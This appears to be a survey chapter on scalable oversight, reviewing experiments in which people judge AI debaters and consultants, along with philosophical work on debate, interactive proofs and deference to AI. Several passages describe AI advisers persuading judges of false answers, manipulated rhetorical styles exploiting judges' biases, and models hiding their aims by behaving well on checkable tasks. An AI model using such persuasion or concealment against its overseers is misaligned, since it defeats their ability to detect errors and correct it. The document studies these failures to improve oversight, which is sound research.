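In consultancy sessions, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued for a false one. Consultants who argued for the truth persuaded mistaken judges about three-quarters of the time. The judges could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to benefit from an adviser who was wrong as often as right. Adding an opponent helped somewhat, as mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates.

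This experiment also tests arguments, and it tests Goldman's second source, agreement from other experts, in a weak form because the advisers cited published research. Researchers had two language models classify the advisers' persuasion strategies. Presenting conflicting evidence was the most common strategy, and appeals to emotion or rapport were rare. The judges could not have used a track record, because random assignment made the consultant's past reliability uninformative.

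For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. In one pair, the United States of the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. The researchers first asked a broader question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and selected judges so that about half got it wrong. Judges then chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

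Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028). Among judges who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The rise to 57.6% comes from 92 of the study's 507 judges, who read a debate on their own and then answered the same question again. They began below the 50% expected by chance because about half held a false general belief and the researchers had written the false statements to fit it. The 80 judges in the consultancy group started ten points higher. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. At the end, 53 of the 92 debate judges and 39 of the 80 consultancy judges were right, and a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference in improvement looks stronger, but the debate group had more room to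 improve because it started lower.

Debate improved accuracy more among judges who began with the wrong general belief (from 20% to 44%) than among the others (from 62% to 70%). Neither change is significant by itself, and the first group still did worse than chance after reading the debate. Another limitation is that the researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have specialists check them.

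Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, and a test of whether the final score beat chance gave p = 1.0. This result is no evidence for transfer, although it does not show that the effect is exactly zero, because the correction for running many tests raises p-values and caps them at 1. The argument for transfer is that this group's final score was almost the same as that of the judges who answered the question they had read about. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better for the transfer group, so the data are also consistent with a large loss in transfer.

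### When judges vote or talk

Irving and Askell had also asked whether groups judge better than individuals. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their judges into trios that had read the same debate and counted each trio's majority vote. The trios' accuracy rose significantly, from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave confident judges' votes more weight, accuracy also rose significantly, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

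Most of the improvement seems to come from the debate. In a similar pool of the data, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so a simple majority vote added very little. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. The shortfall may be noise, but one would also expect it if judges who read the same misleading transcript tend to make the same mistake.

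In another condition, small groups of judges read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Once people have persuaded each other, they can no longer treat their agreement as several separate opinions.

Confidence was still of some use after a debate, since 74% of the judges who were at least 75% confident were right. An overseer could act only on those verdicts, but would then have many fewer to use. The same rule would be risky in consultancy, where confidence rose by 16 points but accuracy did not rise.

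### An adviser that is usually right

Someone who asks an AI system a question normally gets the answer the system prefers, and knows that such systems are right more often than not. Researchers call this arrangement open consultancy. The judge can simply believe the system, which would be pointless if its answers were random. An oversight method that cannot do better than this deference on average needs some other justification for the extra effort.

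In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, participants working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone on exam questions and reading questions. The participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used the experiment's data to examine the conversations. On the exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent the model fewer messages, averaging 4.5 against 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. The gap was wider in a replication by the original team, at 3.6 against 5.8.

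Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. People who did this could outscore both the model and unaided people without evaluating any arguments, because each would fill gaps in the other's knowledge. The advantage would shrink as models came to know more of what lay judges know. The reanalysis can't establish that this happened, because people probably send more messages about hard questions, which they also tend to get wrong. On the reading questions, the length of the conversation made no difference.

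Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the judges would have little knowledge of their own to contribute. The 192 participants in Study 1 each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. The model had been right on exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers put them to it directly, but participants knew only that it was right "most of the time". They gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half of them also began by reading an argument from the model for each of the two answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. (The paper gives the model as GPT-4 when it introduces Study 1, but as GPT-3.5 when it describes the method.)

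On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. With the model's help they reached 71%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's original answers. The group that read the pair of arguments scored 73% and the other group 69%, which was not a significant difference overall. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong.

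Every participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants, more than a third, still answered it correctly. The overall score of 71% implies that participants got about 82% of the other questions right, so they rejected nearly a fifth of the model's correct answers. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they scored slightly lower overall than if they had always accepted its answer.

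Some of the catches were luck, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the model had supported the right answer this time without clearly contradicting itself. In 40 others, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Distrusting a source because it contradicts itself is an example of what Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification, which means inferring how much speakers know from how they perform. Recchia and colleagues point out that this would not work on a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive. Neither they nor Carro and colleagues cite Goldman, and both teams take their ideas about judges mainly from psychology.

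Study 1 also comes closest to testing track records, but its participants never saw the model's record. The experimenters told them that the model was usually right, which is closer to Goldman's third source, appraisal by a third party. None of the four studies varied what judges knew about an adviser's past answers, credentials or interests.

Participants spent a median of seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up, so the study may underestimate what careful judges can do. Some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI system that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate, but they did no better than the rest. Nobody's questioning produced that much improvement. The largest gain came from a participant who had unusually long conversations. This approach brought the imitating system to 84.9% accuracy, apparently by making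 it reconsider its answers at length.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The two can combine when someone who starts by trusting a machine then looks for reasons to keep trusting it. Researchers have studied both at length in people who work with computers, but seldom in experiments on scalable oversight.

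Recchia and colleagues' second study gave people much more opportunity to find the model's mistakes. They hired 106 people in the United Kingdom through a freelancing site, and each person answered 48 questions over several weeks on much the same subjects as before. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new probability. They then searched the web for about twenty minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

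The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. In the first wave of the study, people with lists did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers had changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer. The lists may have been poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a layperson.

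More worryingly, participants were surer of GPT-4's answer after searching the web than before, even when it was wrong and even when they were paid for accuracy. The web should have given them Goldman's second source of evidence, the opinions of other experts. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any claim in it. An answer with a wrong conclusion can contain many true statements, so a diligent searcher may find support for much of it.

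Confirmation bias may not be the only cause, because search results on a difficult point of surgery or evidence law could also mislead someone who had never seen the AI's answer. Separating the two explanations would require a large group to do the same research without that answer. The study included a group that did this, but it had only ten members and the researchers did not assign them at random. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, we can say only that GPT-4's help had no obvious value for someone with twenty minutes and a search engine.

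Recchia and colleagues draw a broader warning from this about what they call the implicit consultancy effect. A judge who knows or can guess what a model has claimed has, in effect, already heard from one adviser before any debate begins. Suppose a company pays someone to check whether its new model is telling the truth about its goals. That person probably assumes the model is very capable and can guess that it will say it is aligned. The company may also prefer a reassuring result. Goldman told novices to ask about the experts' interests, and here it would be sensible to ask about the judge's interests too.

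### Style and the verdict

Goldman admitted that real superiority in argument is hard to tell apart from mere debating skill. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing that worry directly. In the experiment, at Brown University, two AI debaters worked from the same detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each spoke three times, setting out the case, then making an accusation, then replying. They could interpret the facts differently but were told not to invent any. The 369 participants, who had not read the story, each read one debate and decided who was guilty.

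The researchers made 68 dialogues from four stories. Four of the dialogues were plain debates. In the other 64, one side used a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as being impressed by length or technical language, holding on to first impressions or overlooking bad reasoning. Sometimes the side with the true answer used the style and sometimes the other side did, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

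Verdicts moved towards the side with the manipulated style by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues estimated this by modelling the log-odds that a participant would choose side A as α + βX, where X is 1 if side A used the style, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. The 8.6 points are half the difference between side A's chances of being chosen when it used the style and when side B did, so moving the style from one side to the other changes a side's chances by about 17 points.

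The estimates for the four individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant. The study planned for only about five readers per manipulated dialogue, so it had little power to detect which styles work. It supports the general claim that style can move verdicts but provides very little evidence about any one technique.

Before the experiment, the researchers also tested each manipulated dialogue on six language models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and an untrained debater might not find any as effective. Training could select manipulations much more strictly, though, because it would keep whatever won over a very large number of verdicts.

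The paper's title claims more than the experiment can show. No judge heard from only one adviser, so the results cannot establish whether having an opponent made judges more or less resistant to rhetoric. In Rahman and colleagues' study, consultants arguing for wrong answers persuaded about half of the judges who had been correct to change their answers, without any special manipulation. This suggests that removing the opponent would not solve the problem.

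Participants who noticed the manipulation seemed to discount it. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid prompting people to look for it, so some participants may have judged a side biased because they had already rejected it.

The written explanations are more encouraging. Participants who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who stressed other things, such as motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, but it fits Goldman's distinction, because someone who reasons from a physical clue is assessing the case directly and depends less on an impression of the speakers.

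Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of the four mystery stories. The true side spoke first in two of them, and those two may just have been easier. Together, the figures suggest that judges did little better than chance.

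### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main differences in design.

| Study | What the judge lacked | Adviser's answer | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story the debaters could quote | Assigned | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The advisers' reference sources | Assigned | Consultancy | 70% against 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Specialist knowledge | Assigned | Judges' first answers, and consultancy | 41% to 58%; consultancy ended at 49% |
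| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | Specialist knowledge | The model's own | Accepting the model's answer | 71% against 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | Specialist knowledge, but with web access | The model's own | The same answer without a research list | 73% against 74% |
| Liu and colleagues | The detective story | Assigned | Debates without the manipulation | 8.6-point shift |

Debate has succeeded most clearly where the honest side can produce evidence that settles the question. In the hidden-story experiments, an honest debater could often find a passage that showed they were right. Carro and colleagues had no hidden text, and they suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already has. In the detective experiment, neither side was supposed to state a false fact, so there should have been few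 lies to expose. The debaters disagreed about what the facts implied, which left more room for style to matter. A debate about whether safety tests show that a model is trustworthy would probably be more like the detective experiment than the hidden-story experiments.

Who chooses the consultant's answer also matters a great deal. Rahman and colleagues' judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that chose its own answers, then by a rough calculation one that was right about 70% of the time would bring them to 70% accuracy, the same as debate, and a more reliable one would do better than debate. The real threshold might be lower, because people would presumably trust the consultant more if they knew it was usually right.

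The random adviser is still a reasonable test, because oversight is meant partly for models that mislead on purpose, and a model could be right on every question people can check and still deceive them on one they can't. Consultancy with assigned answers tests how judges cope with an adviser they cannot count on, while open consultancy is closer to everyday use, so a method might pass one test and fail the other. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser. Neither of the two 2026 studies made that comparison.

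Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, a method that catches more of the model's mistakes could be worth using even if it doesn't raise average accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, reading both arguments seemed to help people catch more of these mistakes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* describes a similar pattern with AI judges, which did better with debate when the stronger model was wrong but worse when it was right. Recchia and colleagues did not find that people did worse when the model was right. But their finding about mistakes was exploratory, and their second study, which used research lists instead of opposing arguments, showed no such benefit.

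Judges also brought different beliefs to the task. Rahman and colleagues' judges started at about 63% accuracy and those of Carro and colleagues at 41%, so the second group had more errors for a debate to correct. In both studies the beliefs that mattered were about the subject, whereas Recchia and colleagues led people to believe, correctly, that their source was usually right. A judge can reasonably lean towards an adviser that is right 75% of the time, but makes a mistake if any support makes the judge more certain and nothing makes the judge less certain. Epistemologists disagree about how far a person should defer to a better informed source, and these experiments do not settle that question.

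The difficulty of beating deference raises the question of what a lay judge adds to a model that knows more. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI systems did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI system was the stronger partner, but the combination usually did best when the person was stronger.

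A team at Google DeepMind, led in part by a cognitive scientist, is trying to design oversight around such differences, a goal it calls human-AI complementarity. One approach is to give human raters help from an AI system. Another is to combine human and AI ratings, relying on each where it is more dependable. The team hopes to get a better signal for training and monitoring than either could provide alone. It recognises that it is hard to know when to prefer the human or the AI judgement, and to help raters without making them trust the AI system too much or too little. It lists philosophy, psychology, cognitive science, education and human-computer interaction as fields that have already worked on such problems.

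Choosing between a human rating and an AI rating is a version of the novice/expert problem in which one of the putative experts is the overseer. A developer has one advantage over Goldman's novice, because it can score both raters on questions with known answers and build the track records that the judges in these experiments lacked. But it must still decide whether either record predicts accuracy on questions that nobody can check.

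## Philosophical writing on AI debate

Experiments on judges measure how often debate leads people to the right answer, but they can't explain why the debater who is right should be more likely to win, or what a judge should do when no experimenter knows the answer. Several writers have worked on these problems outside philosophy journals, in an online book, two technical papers, an essay and a comment thread.

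### Truth as whatever survives a challenge

The online book *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, 2023) counts as joint work under the grades set out earlier, because its four contributors include a philosophy professor, Thomas Feeney, and people who build machine learning systems. The contributors want to automate both the arguing and the judging, so they need an account of what a debate can establish without a human judge.

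They propose a test for truth, which they are careful not to call a definition:

*P is true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to P.*

Suppose someone thinks their keys are on the ledge. The only coherent challenge to this belief would be that the keys aren't there. Seeing them on the ledge rules out that challenge and directly shows that the belief is true.

One half of the test is that a true claim cannot face a coherent challenge that nobody can defeat. This is nearly true by definition, because such a challenge would be a reason why the claim is false. The other half implies that every false claim faces such a challenge, which is a much bigger assumption. If P is false, then not-P is true, and a challenge to P that survives every possible objection is a sufficient reason to accept not-P. The assumption is therefore that every truth has a sufficient reason. Leibniz called this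 the principle of sufficient reason, and philosophers still argue about it.

Bricman and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the principle. An exhaustive search that found no counterexample would support it only if the absence of a challenge already counted as evidence of truth. They point out that nobody has produced an agreed counterexample, though free choices and random quantum events are candidates. They also cite experiments in which people judged that all sorts of facts must have explanations, even unknowable ones. These experiments are evidence of what people assume, which could be wrong.

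Even if the principle is true, a debate might never end, and debaters with no access to the world could invent a consistent universe in which a false claim holds. Bricman and colleagues conclude "with some regret" that no machine could supply certain knowledge on demand.

A more immediate difficulty for oversight is that someone has to find the challenge in time. The principle of sufficient reason guarantees at most that a dishonest argument has a flaw. In Beth Barnes's debate about water squirting from two pipes, the dishonest argument presumably had one, but she couldn't find it.

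The book also discusses social epistemology. If a certified cheese evaluator praises a Stilton that you think has spoiled, you have a reason to doubt yourself before either of you gives an argument. If the evaluator keeps making absurd judgements, you have a reason to suspect an impostor. An opponent who argues impressively in a debate starts to look more expert, which is a further reason to give way, much as in Goldman's indirect argumentative justification. Bricman and colleagues agree that responding to apparent expertise helps people find the truth, but they set it aside because they want only the strength of the arguments to count.

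They have a good reason, because in their scheme a single model plays every side. Neither side knows more than the other, so a judge would be wrong to infer that the winner is the better expert. The judge can instead infer that one position was easier to defend. The same applies to many experiments on debate, in which both debaters are copies of one model.

### A formula in place of the judge

To replace the judge, Bricman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called ArgRank. It relies on a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For each ordered pair of statements in a debate, that model produces a support score *s* and a contradiction score *c*, and ArgRank combines them into a weight:

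*w = eˢ / (eˢ + eᶜ)*

A weight near 1 means strong support, a weight near 0 means a strong attack, and 0.5 is neutral. ArgRank then applies PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, so that a statement scores highly when other high-scoring statements support it. A debater's result is the average score of their statements, scaled so that the debaters' results add up to 1.

DebateGPT is a language model that learns by debating itself. It writes the statements for every party, ArgRank scores the parties, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of statement that scored well. The updated model then generates the next round of debates. Some debates also include facts that belong to no party, as a stand-in for evidence about the world. Bricman and colleagues expected the model to behave like a lawyer who will argue for any client. They hoped that bias would largely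 cancel out because the model argues every side with the same skill.

The results were poor. The team used ChatGPT to help write 35 debates, and three members who had not helped generate them voted on the winners. ArgRank picked the majority's winner 54% of the time, about the rate of a coin toss. An older method from computational argumentation did so 80% of the time, but a person had to translate each debate into a formal language and decide which side to prefer when two arguments cancelled each other out. The fully trained DebateGPT beat its untrained version in 59% of 64 debates, but if the two were equally good, a result at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six.

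A test of the small language models helps to explain why. The team wrote 100 valid arguments of the form "If the dog detects an intruder, it barks. It does not bark. So it does not detect an intruder." They also wrote 100 invalid ones, in which the absence of an intruder was taken to show that the dog would not bark. The smallest model ranked a valid argument above an invalid one about 70% of the time, and the largest about 48%. When the team recombined the same phrases into valid but odd arguments, such as one about a dog that barks only when there is no intruder, models of every size did about as well as chance. The models seem to have responded to how sensible the sentences sounded rather than to whether the conclusion followed.

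These models were tiny by today's standards, and a modern one would probably follow the logic much better. But the scheme would still depend on human judgement, because the small models learned what counts as support from examples people had labelled. In one example, a girl making a snow angel supports the conclusion that a girl is playing outside, but only if you assume people make snow angels outdoors. The labellers' assumptions become part of the scoring, and debaters trained on that scoring can exploit any mistakes in it.

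One reader raised a similar objection when the book came out. The reader saw no evidence that training had made the models better at arguing, and thought debaters would learn to satisfy the scoring method's standards even where those differed from the truth. One author agreed that the early results were poor and said they would now replace ArgRank with established methods from computational argumentation.

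### A person defends, and a model objects

In *Elenchus*, Allen (2026) also treats argument as a test of coherence, but gives the model a smaller role. A human expert defends a position, a language model looks for conflicts in it, and the expert makes the final decision. The purpose is to build knowledge bases, which are structured records of what experts in a field accept and what follows from it. Allen argues that experts don't already have such structures in their heads, and only work out what they are committed to when someone challenges them.

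A position consists of the claims the expert asserts and the claims the expert denies. The model can propose a tension, written Γ |~ Δ, which means that nobody can coherently assert everything in Γ while denying everything in Δ. For example, suppose a pharmacist asserts that a herbal remedy changes how the liver breaks down a blood thinner, but denies that patients on the blood thinner should avoid the remedy. The model proposes a tension between the two. The pharmacist can withdraw either one, reword a claim to remove the conflict, or reject the tension because the effect is too small to matter. If the pharmacist accepts the tension and gives up the denial, the system records that the first claim supports the advice to avoid the remedy. If the pharmacist rejects the tension, the system records no such link. A new fact, such as a very low dose, can also defeat an inference that was good without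 it.

This design would have to change without the philosophy it draws on. Its logic comes from Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom, and uses Brandom's view that a sentence gets its meaning from what follows from it and what it rules out. The structure of the dialogue comes from Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who analyses deduction as an exchange between someone who defends a claim and a sceptic who tests it. These sources are mostly philosophy of language and logic. Allen does not use the literature on how a novice should choose between experts, and has little need to, because the person in this dialogue is the expert.

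That is also the main difference from debate, where the judge knows less than the debaters and has to decide which of them to believe. In Elenchus the person knows the subject and only has to decide whether an objection is good. Allen argues that this limits the harm from the model's unreliability, since a mistaken objection wastes one turn and has no further effect. An objection the model fails to raise is more serious, because nobody else is looking for it. The arrangement would protect a layperson much less, since someone who cannot recognise a good objection may reject it, or may give up a true belief because a bad objection sounded convincing.

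Allen tested the system on PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. A single session produced tensions that matched design decisions documented in a later analysis of the standard. This is encouraging, but the standard is public, so the language model's training data may well have included discussions of it. A better test would use a subject whose disputes nobody had written down.

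Elenchus could help researchers test safety cases, though Allen did not propose it as an oversight method. A researcher who had drafted a safety case could defend it against a model that looks for conflicts between the case's assumptions. This would make the case more coherent, but a coherent case can still be false.

### Accepting one answer without seeing inside the model

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reverses these roles, so that the model defends a claim and the person tests it. The paper is about someone who receives an argument they could not have produced and cannot see how the model arrived at it. The person has to check consequences of the claim, or steps in an argument for it, rather than rely on the model's explanation of itself, which may be plausible without describing what produced the answer.

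The protocol keeps the claim fixed and gives the person a limited number of rounds. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. The model's answers to requests for clarification may suggest what to check next, but they don't count towards the threshold.

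The paper proves that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever strategy the model uses. The proof requires bounds, in every round, on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If the threshold can be reached, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, across rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

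Extra checks can therefore make people more likely to reject a true claim. Suppose a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, even allowing for the person's mistakes. If a claim must pass five checks to be accepted, the chance of accepting a false one is at most 1 in 32. But if each round has a 95% chance of going right for a true claim, that claim is guaranteed only a 77% chance of passing all five. Smaller checks can help, because people make fewer mistakes on them. In an example with assumed figures for mental effort, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet both error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort does not.

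Random checks save effort when a false claim would fail many of them, as a wrong matrix product does under a well-known test. But in the paper's example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, one random check finds it only 2% of the time, so the organiser would do better to go through the whole list. An argument that a new AI system is trustworthy might contain one bad step among hundreds of good ones, and nobody knows how often a given check would expose it.

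This is close to what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, since the person relies on checks rather than on the speaker's credentials or manner. Hardwig's layperson needed good reasons to think the expert competent and sincere, but the proof holds even if the model is trying to deceive. Someone still has to work out how often each check would pass a false claim, though, and a layperson who can't verify that figure has to trust whoever supplied it.

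The paper draws mainly on complexity theory and statistics. Its contribution to oversight is to allow for human error, whereas some formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining the right answer. The paper cites earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

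In the paper's simulations, a second language model acted as the checker on two sets of difficult exam questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. It rejected most of the wrong answers that a model had been told to defend. Because the simulations had no human participants, they do not show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

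### Work with no quick empirical check

The proof covers only claims that are definitely true or false and that someone can test in small pieces. Much AI safety research is not like that. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether people could hand this research to AI systems and still tell good work from bad. He divides research by how people evaluate it. They evaluate what he calls "number-go-up" research by checking whether a measurement improved, normal science by looking at experiments, predictions and mathematics, and conceptual research mostly by thinking about it. His examples of conceptual research include philosophy and forecasting the long-term future, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

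One reader objected that ordinary science needs conceptual thinking too, so nobody could train a good AI scientist mainly on experimental feedback. Carlsmith agreed that science needs such thinking, but said his categories concern how research is evaluated. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains that Einstein's work on relativity was a conceptual breakthrough but does not count as conceptual research in this sense, because other scientists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

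Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating work and evaluating the process that produced it. Debate and other forms of scalable oversight help people evaluate the work. He doubts how far they can go, since it is hard to imagine them enabling ordinary online workers to assess new research in string theory. Evaluating the process means studying how an AI system behaves on tasks people can check, and perhaps examining its internal workings, to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't check. Epistemologists draw a similar distinction between assessing an expert's argument and assessing the expert. Evaluating the process resembles Goldman's use of track records, and is likewise less reliable when the new questions differ from the old ones. A system that was hiding its aims could also behave well on exactly the tasks people can check.

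His plan starts where evaluation is easiest. AI systems would first do large amounts of experimental safety research, including tests of oversight methods, and people would use the results to help evaluate the conceptual work. He thinks this has a real chance of success, though he lists many ways it could fail, including lack of time.

Oversight researchers did respond to this essay. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, analyse a plan partly inspired by Carlsmith's and argue that it could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They are less confident than Carlsmith that experimental safety research is easy to evaluate. For instance, when an AI system searches for ways to make another model misbehave, it must choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. The experiments also measure stand-ins for what researchers care about, since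 nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Physicists could safely be wrong for decades about light travelling through an invisible ether, but AI safety researchers may not have that long to correct a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also say that debate may not solve the problem of how to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose five experiments each have a one in five chance of being misleading. All five will mislead about once in 3,000 times if they are independent, but one time in five if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. A judge could assess each experiment correctly and still be far too confident in the combined evidence. This is Goldman's point about the guru's followers, applied to experiments. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing versions of debate have no good way to deal with this.

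### Whether debate can handle philosophy

In his later essay *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats philosophy as a narrower field than conceptual research. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, expects debate to have the most trouble with philosophy. In 2025 Dai raised this with Irving in comments on the debate safety case, which assumes "good human input".

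Dai worried that judges in debates, or models imitating them, would face questions unlike any they had faced before. People deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and may be hard for machines to learn. A judge might answer in confusion, or a debater might find an unfamiliar argument that tricks the judge. One participant replied that the safety case already includes measures meant to keep the questions similar to those in training and to continue training during use. Dai pointed out that the problem could also arise during training.

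Irving broadly agreed with the concern. His team was already working on protocols that assume people are usually right about ordinary questions, and that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from them. He conceded that if the important questions are all far from ordinary ones, debate will be of little use compared with less careful methods. But he thought researchers could make debate work for more questions by turning parts of a subject into code or proofs, so that less depended on human judgement.

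Dai's best argument was against that last step. Philosophers have often produced formal theories that looked right at first but turned out to be flawed. His examples were decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction. He knew of no lasting formal solution to a philosophical problem. People also accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, as the long split between analytic and continental philosophy suggests. Dai hoped that people could still make progress if left alone, but doubted that they could under pressure from systems trained to persuade.

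Irving replied that both theories had lasted in the way Newton's physics has, which is wrong but still works across a wide range of cases. Dai answered that we don't know the range in which the philosophical theories work, and that an AI system relying on Newton for every physics question would be a disaster, especially if it had adversaries.

Irving's strongest reply was that physicists noticed where Newton's theory broke down long before they had a replacement. Similarly, a debate might establish that a philosophical theory cannot settle a particular question, even if no judge could understand the better theory. The overseer would then decline to answer. Declining limits what people can get from AI systems that know the better theory, and Irving acknowledged that this approach works only if people can do without that theory. Caution would not be enough if competing AI systems gained a decisive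 advantage from it. Irving thought Dai's worries were less likely to matter than Dai did, but he did not think they were unlikely to matter.

Irving's analogy is weakest on how people discover a theory's limits. Physicists had measurements that conflicted with Newton's theory, whereas philosophers mostly have imagined cases in which a theory's answer seems wrong, and Dai expects debaters to manipulate that kind of judgement. Still, noticing that a theory fails in a strange case is usually easier than finding a better theory, so declining to answer may be possible more often than answering well. Neither Irving nor Dai mentioned Hardwig in the exchange, but his advice to suspend belief when the best experts disagree is similar and has the same drawback when someone has to act.

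Another participant argued that Dai had combined two problems. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, and these are as common in technical subjects as in philosophy. Other questions, which the participant thought included those in ethics and decision theory, have no independent answer, and people have to decide what they want after reflection. A bad decision on these questions could be a catastrophe, but it would not show that debate had failed to do what it was designed for. The distinction helps only if judges can tell which kind of question they face, and philosophers also disagree about which questions belong to which kind.

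Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It argues that people are reasonably competent at questions whose answers nobody can verify, so we should expect AI systems to become very competent at them. It rejects the suggestion that people are competent only because the answers depend on human attitudes, since the nature of time, for example, does not. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the debaters could be good philosophers. Dai was concerned about the people judging them, and a more capable debater is also better at finding the mistakes those people are prone to make.

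## Social epistemologists on when to believe an AI system

Unlike a debate judge, who always hears from an opponent, most people who ask an AI system a question hear only its answer and have to decide how far to trust it over their own reasons. Philosophers were already arguing about how far to trust human authorities over one's own reasons, and some have now extended the argument to AI.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

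Preemption is the view that an authority's judgement should replace your own reasons, not just be added to them. Linda Zagzebski has defended it for human authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether it should also apply to AI systems that are reliably more accurate than their users. He thinks such systems could count as authorities even if they have no beliefs, because authority depends on being better placed to find the truth and able to help others find it.

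The main argument for preemption is that if a source has a better track record than you, you do best by adopting its answers, because mixing in your own opinion risks making you less accurate.

Suppose an AI system reads chest scans correctly 95% of the time, a doctor does so 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. On one scan, the system reports cancer, but the doctor sees a harmless scar. Under preemption, the doctor sets their own reading aside and accepts the system's. A doctor who always did this would be right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for one who stuck to their own reading in half of all disagreements. The experiment in which lay judges scored slightly worse than the model's own answers also gives some support to preemption.

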